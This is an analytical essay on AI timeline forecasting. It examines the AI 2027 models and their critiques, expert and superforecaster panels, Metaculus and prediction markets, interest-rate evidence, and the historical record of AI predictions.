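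Titotal reports that a Reddit user ran the *AI 2027* code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because the simulation also included slower curves.

The nanosecond test is slightly unfair because, if doublings get easier as systems improve, a system that weak should double its horizon much more slowly than every four months. But the test does show which inputs determine the date. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10%, the horizon would become infinite after 80 months, and at 15% after 27. The original model used 10% in every simulation.

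### How the authors replied to titotal

Lifland and Kokotajlo defended super-exponential growth by arguing that very long tasks probably differ less in difficulty than short ones, so advancing from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seems easier for AI than advancing from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. Titotal replied that, with the model's typical inputs, AI would advance from tasks of 1,000 working years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks, and asked what could change so much in that time.

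The argument makes it plausible that each doubling will eventually take less time, but it doesn't show when this starts or by how much. Past data can't settle those questions yet. Titotal fitted two super-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months.

Titotal also applied the model to past years, a test that needs no new data. Titotal calculated that the equation for AI's help with research implied that progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI tools had sped up progress by 3% to 30%.

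Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had shared didn't represent the model well, and that they should have explained more clearly where they had adjusted its inputs by judgment. At first they said the critique wouldn't move their median much, but Lifland later said it might. They still considered theirs the "least bad" model available, because a simpler one leaves out important factors, such as AI's effect on research.

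That defence is partly right, since a model that leaves out a factor for lack of data treats its effect as zero. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* sides partly with the authors and calls titotal too strict in places about matching past data. But the best available model can still be too inaccurate to plan around, which was titotal's main concern. Lifland himself thought that without the disputed curve, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be significantly lower, though still above 10%.

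### The AI Futures Model

The group replaced the model in December 2025. The new version, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), first projects how computing, staff and AI help will increase effective compute, then calculates when there will be enough for an automated coder. A later stage covers *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them.

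With Lifland's typical inputs, the old model's forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder was January 2027, and the new model's was December 2031. The group broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing and staff | 1 year |
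| Limited computing for experiments | 1 year |

The old model assumed that software progress never got harder. Suppose researchers need a year to double their software's efficiency, and each further doubling takes 30% more work. If AI doubles the researchers' output, the next doubling takes six months, and the following ones take 7.8, 10.1 and 13.2 months. Unless AI's help keeps growing, the fourth doubling therefore takes longer than the original year. The old model would have kept every doubling at six months. It also had a bug that exaggerated AI's help along the way.

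The group says these improvements changed its views more than new evidence did. A forecast date that moves five years mainly because the modelling improved is uncertain by at least several years.

The published medians also partly reflect the forecasters' own judgment of the model's output. With Lifland's inputs, the model's median for an automated coder was late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo kept the model's median of late 2029. With his inputs, assuming exponential instead of super-exponential growth would have moved the date to 2034.

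By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project gave several reasons, including new METR data, which led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The required horizon was still a guess, unlike the doubling time, which came from measurements. With a constant doubling time, changing the required horizon alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the total shift.

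### A simpler model in August 2026

In August the group's dates moved only slightly earlier, even though it now relied mostly on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, instead of time horizons. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the group extrapolates the uplift minus 1.

The AI Futures Project also published a version with only three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The doubling time applies to uplift minus 1, which must grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19) = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, with time counted from August 2026.

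| Change | Date |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | April 2030 |
| Present uplift of 4, from an Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | February 2030 |
| Required uplift of 32, from the full model | September 2028 |

The required uplift matters less than how much AI helps today and how fast that help is growing, and companies could measure both.

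The group also extrapolated time horizons and the revenue of the leading AI company, and all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But he had guessed inputs for all three, and the group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously chosen values that fitted their existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs.

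### Grading *AI 2027* against events

The scenario contains dated predictions, so its pace can be compared with reality. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a self-assessment, did this for 2025 and put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. At that rate, something that happens 24 months into the scenario would take about 37 months in reality.

Their August estimate was 70% to 90%. Progress may have sped up, but the authors had also removed old predictions about benchmarks and computing from the calculation, so the two figures alone don't show how much of the rise is real. The pace affects the forecast, because the authors calculated that an automated coder would arrive in 2028 at a pace of 65% and in mid-2027 at a pace of 75%.

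The authors published the 2025 predictions and grades in a spreadsheet, so outsiders can check the benchmark scores but not the estimates of how much AI speeds up research inside companies. The authors have since lowered their estimate of that speedup at the start of the scenario. Their largest error was about how much the public would care about AI. They now wonder whether they chose a poor measure. That may be true, but they raised the doubt only after the prediction turned out wrong.

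A good grade so far is little evidence for the scenario's most dramatic part, in which automated research speeds up progress enormously, because forecasters who disagree about that part can make equally good short-term predictions. In a 2025 survey described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026), people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 did about as well on that year's questions as people who expected it later. Kokotajlo ranked 41st out of 413.

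### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The models' early dates depend partly on AI helping to build better AI. The most striking evidence for this comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this doubling time to about 3.5 months because the newest model was above Anthropic's usual trend.

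Staff can misjudge how much AI helps them, as the programmers in METR's 2025 experiment did. The group correctly answers that a constant exaggeration wouldn't affect the doubling time, but some of the rise could come from surveying different people and averaging their answers differently. The earlier figure is a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean.

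AI also speeds up research by less than it speeds up coding. If programming takes half of a project's time and AI makes programming four times as fast, the project takes 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 of its original time, so it goes 1.6 times as fast. Even instant programming would only double the speed, and researchers would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

For progress to keep accelerating without more computing, each improvement in AI has to make the next one come sooner. The same arithmetic applies to time horizons. In the original *AI 2027* model, once AI did all the research, each doubling of its speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the last. If the first took six months, infinitely many would fit into 20 months. In the AI Futures Project's newer model, with typical inputs and improvement coming only from better research taste, each doubling takes 20% longer than the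 last. If the first took six months, the tenth would take 31. Doublings got shorter in 38% of the newer model's simulations. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues also judged that the feedback was not currently strong enough to make progress accelerate in this way.

AI could speed up research considerably without causing such an explosion. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicts faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, partly because AI has become more useful for AI research.

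Naam's analysis of OpenAI's internal records suggests a smaller speed-up. If coding uplift grows as slowly as the task lengths in those records, it could take well over five months to double. A doubling time of ten months would delay the automated coder to 2030.

Anthropic's faster gains on its capabilities index don't prove that AI is speeding up AI research, because they may have other causes. In December 2025, Kokotajlo suggested that the general speed-up since 2024 came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which he, like Ord, didn't expect to last. A company could measure AI's contribution more directly by randomly assigning research teams its newest model or an older one, giving them the same computing budget, and comparing how much each team improves the next system.

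## Judging crowd forecasts, superforecasters and markets

One person's guess about one input to a forecasting model can move the predicted date by years. When many people forecast the date directly, each person's guesses matter less, and organisers can reward those who turn out to be right. To judge the combined forecast, a reader needs to know who took part, whether they had an incentive to be accurate, and how accurate similar forecasts have been.

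### How each method produces a number

On Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability for an event, or a curve that shows how likely each possible date is. The site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and it scores users once the outcome is clear. Users compete mainly for points and a public record, though some tournaments have cash prizes.

A forecasting tournament has a fixed list of questions and usually prize money. The organisers decide who can enter, and they combine the answers, often by taking the median.

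An expert panel is closer to a survey. The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. Every month it sends questions to more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and it publishes each group's median. The panelists know that the institute will compare their answers with what happens.

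In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 30 cents, traders who think the event has more than a 30% chance can expect to profit by buying it, and those who think it has less can expect to profit by selling it. The price therefore serves as the traders' combined estimate of the event's probability.

Good scoring rules reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. Prizes for only the top few can remove this incentive, because someone with extreme forecasts has a better chance of coming first.

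Rewards work badly for distant events. The Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) can stay open until 2200. Users may wait years for a score, and many will have left the site by then.

### What Tetlock found about forecasting skill

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who is now the Forecasting Research Institute's chief scientist, spent almost twenty years collecting predictions from 284 political and economic experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the average expert did only slightly better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules.

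His next project was more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament on world events. Most of the questions resolved within a year. Tetlock's team won, partly by picking out the volunteers with the best scores, whom it called superforecasters. Most of them stayed near the top in later years, so their results weren't just luck. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a Brier score of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined forecasts and 0.195 for those of ordinary participants. It also points out that tournament questions are much more clearly defined than most real problems.

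Much less is known about longer periods. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that the experts in his first study did little better than chance on questions about five years ahead. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published results for forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, looking up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Long-range skill therefore seems possible on some subjects, but no comparable study exists for AI, and the subjects tested were slow-moving ones on which "no change" was usually right.

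### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt and his research group commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025, and each question had a $5,000 prize pool. The two best-known benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of school and university subjects.

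For June 2022, the forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, but the results were 50.3% and 68%. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) showed that both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions, so the forecasts were overconfident as well as too low. Progress in recognising actions in videos was also somewhat faster than forecast. Progress was slower than forecast only in recognising images altered to fool the system.

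The MATH result was partly luck. The 50.3% score came out on the day of the deadline, and the previous record was about 7%, so the same forecast would have been too high if the deadline had been one day earlier. But the forecasters should have allowed for a jump like this, and they gave it almost no chance.

Hypermind's software also limited how wide a curve people could enter. To check whether this explained the miss, Steinhardt looked at a forecast without that limit, which he had bought from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. Samotsvety's forecast was for 2026, and the score reached in 2022 was already higher than three-quarters of the outcomes the group considered likely for 2026.

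Forecasters did better in the second year. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) found that the Metaculus crowd's forecasts and his own published ones were both well calibrated, with Metaculus slightly ahead. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated at the time that combining two already published methods would give 74.2%.

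Two benchmarks are too few to rank groups of forecasters with any confidence. One participant said he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months. Even skilled forecasters can't use results that companies keep secret.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months to forecast dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They worked in teams, and the organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

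The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions. The table shows the chances participants gave to four AI results that later occurred. QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts.

| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
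| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, so their Brier score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. Experts had given it 8.6%, for a score of (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. The two scores are similar, although the experts thought the result almost four times as likely.

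One miss like this proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave 2.3% to each of 100 unrelated events would have about a 90% chance of seeing at least one happen, and critics would probably focus on that miss.

Several misses in the same direction are harder to explain as bad luck than one. If the four results in the table were unrelated, multiplying the probabilities would give a chance of all four happening of about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. But the results were related, since a better language model is likely to score higher on all four. The superforecasters' combined chance could therefore have been much higher, though no more than the 2.3% they gave to the Olympiad result alone.

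The participants weren't too cautious about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper by 2024 than it was, and at least 30 times as much carbon to be captured from the air as actually was. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a rule that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about slow changes or unlikely events. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

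The tournament's long-range AI forecasts are even less certain. It asked when an "advanced AI" would be able to pass a long Turing test, answer expert questions, program and learn a video game. In a summary written with the institute, Rose Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median date was 2060, compared with 2046 for the nine AI experts who answered. On the day the tournament closed, Metaculus users expected the first general AI system by 2040, even though their definition also required it to control a robot.

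The superforecasters' answers depended heavily on the question. They gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed. In a questionnaire after the tournament, they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. The questionnaire defined AGI more strictly, as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or would transform the world just as profoundly. It also offered no prizes for accuracy, so the stricter definition may not explain the whole difference.

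### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress during 2025. It recruited mainly through social media and its own newsletter, so most participants already followed AI closely. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people.

| Measure | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
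| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human experts' level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

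The benchmark forecasts were good overall. Two were almost exactly right, one was too high, and Cybench was the only large miss. But OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so anyone who answered after that had less left to predict.

Revenue was nearly double the forecast. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave participants an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Most of the error, however, came from underestimating growth. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, which is still far below the result.

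The participants also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it. Their forecasts were too low on revenue and this danger but too high on public concern, so "too cautious" doesn't describe them well.

### LEAP's early results

LEAP's computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and AI industry experts gave similar forecasts in the first three monthly surveys. Only 7.8% of the comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference, and about 5% would by chance. This is some evidence that the absence of company researchers from the AI Impacts surveys matters less than it might seem, but it is limited because only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry experts worked for a leading AI company.

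Individual experts disagree much more than the groups do. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

In a late 2025 survey, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

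A reader replied that the test had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the best models had each solved just one, but together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, which by the reader's count added only two to the problems AI had already solved. That makes the jump less impressive, but the experts were asked to forecast the best score of a single model, and their forecast was still far too low.

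In April and May 2026 LEAP's panelists forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had even closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. (Naam's figure for the same model is four hours.)

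The experts' median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Going from 1.5 hours to 8 takes 2.4 doublings, or about ten months if horizons double every four months. So the experts must either have expected the trend to slow sharply or not have calculated where it led. If the horizon passes eight hours in 2027, their forecast will be another large underestimate.

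The AGI dates that reporters quote most often come from the same survey. They assume the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median forecast for that was 80% in both groups. Under that assumption, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, and the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Without it, the experts' chances fall to roughly 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and their median moves to the late 2050s.

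The panelists also rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040, as they had done nine months earlier. On a ten-point scale, the experts' average rose by 0.2 and the superforecasters' by 0.4, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. Three-quarters of the participants changed their rating by no more than one point.

The institute's summary of the rapid-progress scenario drew criticism, and so did a summary of superforecasters' views on when AI would beat a test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to calling those views "bullish" and argued that the full report gave a very different picture. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

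### How Metaculus's dates moved

The table shows the median dates for Metaculus's two questions about general AI. The figure for December 2024 in the last column comes from 80,000 Hours, the one for March 2026 from Longterm Wiki, and those for October 2022 from Hadshar.

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | 2031 |
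| August 2025 | April 2027 | — |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | — | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The median forecast date for weakly general AI moved 20 months later between December 2024 and July 2026, then almost a year earlier by October. The median date for the first general AI system moved two years later, then a little earlier, and then two years earlier between July and October 2026. The last change came around the time of the OpenAI model that Brockman linked to the start of the AGI era, though a median can't show why people changed their forecasts.

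A forecast date can keep moving later even when the forecasting is good. Suppose someone thinks an event has the same chance of happening every month, with a median wait of two years. If a year passes without the event, her median wait is still two years, so her median date is now a year later. The Metaculus date for weakly general AI fits this pattern: it was 24 months away in December 2024 and 25 months away in July 2026. Larger moves, like the one in autumn 2026, happen only when people change their minds.

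Oddly, in late October 2026, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI had already arrived by 23 September. Some may have thought that an existing system qualified but that nobody had demonstrated it, and others may not have updated old forecasts.

The site's questions don't fit together well either. Its users expect superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to September 2027, their date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before their date for the first general AI system. Medians don't strictly add up like this, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to treat the month in a Metaculus date as meaningful.

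### Why markets say little about distant AI

Prediction markets work well when many people trade and the answer comes soon. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a market on the same question as Metaculus's, but its page lists only 23 traders, and it doesn't close until 2100. It also uses play money, so traders can't make money by correcting a bad price. Its expected date of 2036 is an average, so it can't be compared directly with Metaculus's median.

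Another problem with real-money markets is that traders have to tie up their money for years. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 14 years if AGI has arrived by then, and a trader thinks the chance is 60%. If she could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the most she should pay is 0.60/1.04¹⁴, or 35 cents. A contract that pays $1 if AGI *hasn't* arrived is worth 0.40/1.04¹⁴, or 23 cents, to her. Since the two prices should add up to $1, she would bet against AGI only if the first contract cost more than 77 cents. She has no reason to trade at any price between 35 and 77 cents, even though 35% and 77% are very different forecasts. An exchange can reduce this problem by paying interest on the money it holds.

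A winning bet could also be worth little or nothing, because nobody collects if AGI kills everyone, and an extra dollar matters less if AGI makes everyone rich. Suppose the same trader thinks money would be useless in half of the futures with AGI. She should then weigh a 30% chance of winning money she can use against a 40% chance of losing her stake. Even without the delay, her fair price is 0.30/0.70, or 43 cents, although she thinks AGI is 60% likely. The market price can therefore be low even when traders expect AGI.

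### The argument from interest rates

In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish looked for a forecast in long-term real interest rates, which are set in a much larger market. They argued that these inflation-adjusted rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. The "EMH" in the title is the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.

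Their argument covers good and bad outcomes alike. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. With fewer savers, borrowers have to offer higher rates. A standard formula expresses this:

real interest rate = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth they expect in their spending, *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses value to them as they get richer, and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction. With *ρ* = 1%, *γ* = 1, *g* = 2% and *δ* = 0, the rate is 3%. If people were sure that growth would be 30%, the rate would be 31%.

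In January 2023 investors were lending to the American government for 30 years at only about 1.5% above inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either investors didn't expect transformative AI in the next few decades or bond prices were badly wrong. Someone who thought the prices were wrong could bet on higher rates and would profit as soon as other investors changed their minds. The bet is therefore much more attractive than a contract that pays only when AGI arrives.

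One reply is that investors may not have thought about the question. Few have studied AI timelines, and those few could not move a bond market worth trillions of dollars. Investors also seemed slow to react to Covid, since American share prices reached a record in February 2020, when the disease was already spreading outside China. On this view, investors don't expect transformative AI, but their opinion isn't good evidence about whether it is coming.

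Another reply is that AI might make people save *more*. A worker who expects machines to take her job and enrich the owners of capital has a strong reason to buy capital now. If enough people do this, interest rates could fall even while everyone expects AI to transform the economy.

Interest rates are also a poor guide to modest probabilities. Under the same formula, if investors saw a 20% chance that growth would jump from 2% to 30% in five years, the ten-year rate would rise only from 3% to about 4.6%, because the 80% chance of ordinary growth has more influence on what a safe bond is worth. American ten-year real rates rose by about 2.5 percentage points in 2022, mostly because the central bank was fighting inflation, so a 1.6-point rise caused by AI would be hard to pick out.

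Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate AI's effect on interest rates in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by looking at bond markets around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term rates usually fell and stayed lower for weeks. On the theory above, this means investors came to expect less growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. But they studied few releases, and other news also moved the markets in those weeks. Interest rates are therefore fair evidence that most investors weren't confident that transformative AI would arrive soon, but they can't rule out that investors gave it a real chance.

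### Whether missing on benchmarks means missing on AGI

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that AI has consistently surprised experts for over a decade. If forecasters keep underestimating progress on benchmarks, readers might reasonably conclude that their AGI dates are also too late.

Forecasts of benchmark results and of AGI both depend on how fast researchers will solve hard problems. Someone who gave AI a 2% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025 misjudged that speed, and probably used the same judgment to predict when AGI would arrive. The errors also extend beyond benchmarks. Even a group that expected very fast progress predicted only about half of AI companies' actual revenue, which is a rough measure of how useful customers find their products.

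The counterargument is that benchmark performance may improve faster than other parts of AI. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 questions that Metaculus users had forecast for prizes. The users underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Across all the questions, he found no bias towards slow or fast progress. Prieto doubts how much the overestimates matter, since some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that researchers rarely use for AI. Most of the questions were also settled before or soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared.

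People can also agree about benchmarks and disagree about AGI. Epoch contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who argues that AGI is decades away. A forecaster who shares Erdil's timeline could still expect fast progress on benchmarks if he thinks that high scores leave most of the work toward AGI undone. A surprising score would then give him little reason to change his timeline.

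The misses are a good reason to distrust late forecast dates for benchmark-like tasks, such as programming problems that a computer can grade. They are a weaker reason to expect AGI sooner, and nobody knows how to convert a 38-point error on the MATH benchmark into a number of years.

Sarma and colleagues want to use accuracy on questions that resolve in six to 24 months to decide whose long-range forecasts deserve more weight. The 2022 tournament gives little support for this so far, because participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks by 2100.

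The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, though only five of those experts answered. If he hasn't said so, the Brier scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081. Both are excellent, so they will hardly help anyone decide which group to trust about 2050.

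## Checking the record of earlier predictions

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050, but people have been predicting thinking machines since the 1950s, and many of their deadlines have passed. Sceptics cite the failures to dismiss new forecasts and futurists cite their own successes to support them, but neither practice is fair unless someone has counted all the predictions, including the unremarkable ones.

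### How to score a record

A grader should start by collecting every dated prediction a person or field has made. People mostly remember predictions that were very wrong or surprisingly accurate, so a sample drawn from memory can't be used to calculate a success rate.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, marks each prediction as either falsified or open. It has no label for predictions that came true, so every settled prediction on the site is a failure. It lists a Minsky quotation without mentioning that it is disputed. It also marks a 2016 remark by Mark Zuckerberg as falsified, although the remark begins "One of our goals" and so describes a goal rather than a prediction.

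Graders should write down what would make a prediction correct before they look up what happened, because knowing the outcome affects how people read vague wording. The forecaster shouldn't be the only grader. It helps to have two people grade separately and compare their answers.

The next step is to compare the score with that of a simple rule, such as "no change". Suppose someone gives each of 20 new technologies a 70% chance of arriving within ten years, and eight arrive. Her average Brier score is 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.33. The "no change" rule, which gives every technology a 0% chance, scores a worse 0.40, so she beats it even though most of the technologies did not arrive. If only four had arrived, she would have done worse than the rule, scoring 0.41 against its 0.20.

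### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of AI predictions as a group. It used a literature search by researchers at the Singularity Institute, who found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If the forecaster gave a date by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving, he used it. If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, so "between 2020 and 2040" became 2030. For a group of experts, he took the median expert's date. If someone had dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, such as superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. He had to use his judgment for some statements, such as "within thirty years", which could be a range or an end date.

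The dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Most often, the predicted date was 16 to 25 years away, as in 21 of the 62 predictions that the study attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 it attributed to others. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that recent predictions probably had the same faults as the failed ones.

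The cluster is suspicious because a date about 20 years away is convenient for the forecaster. It is soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant, but nobody can prove the prediction wrong for most of a career. The data didn't support another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

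### What AI Impacts corrected

The finding about experts came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. The study apparently used a column that recorded how people had reached their predictions. In that column, the label "expert authority" seems to cover both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Five people, including Kurzweil and Moravec, therefore appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the mistake.

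Armstrong also sorted the predictions by what the forecasters did for a living. In the table, "AGI researchers" are people who worked specifically on general AI.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

People who were trying to build AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. The AGI builders may have known more, or they may have chosen the work because they were already optimistic. The new figures don't show which group was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates are still in the future. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse".

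AI Impacts also cleaned the data by removing survey results, duplicates, repeated predictions by one person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI, and by adding some missing predictions. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that this cut the 95 entries to 65, but the median date stayed at 2030. The group also objected to the coding, because taking the midpoint of a range can put "AI in about 100 years" and "AI within about 100 years" 50 years apart, though they probably mean much the same.

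AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a subtler fault in the comparison with failed predictions. Short-range predictions fail first, so they are overrepresented among the known failures. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30. If no AI had arrived by the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions would have failed. Half of those six would be ten-year predictions, compared with a third of all nine. If the failures have the same mix of short-range and long-range predictions as the whole collection, as they did in the study, forecasters must have changed how far ahead they predicted.

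When AI Impacts compared predictions made before and after 2000, the predicted dates were a similar number of years away. The exceptions were six public predictions from before 1980, which were all shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of being shorter, all six would be shorter only 1.6% of the time.

### Simon and Newell on chess

In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a speech in Pittsburgh that he had written with Allen Newell, another founder of AI research. In the published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), they predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

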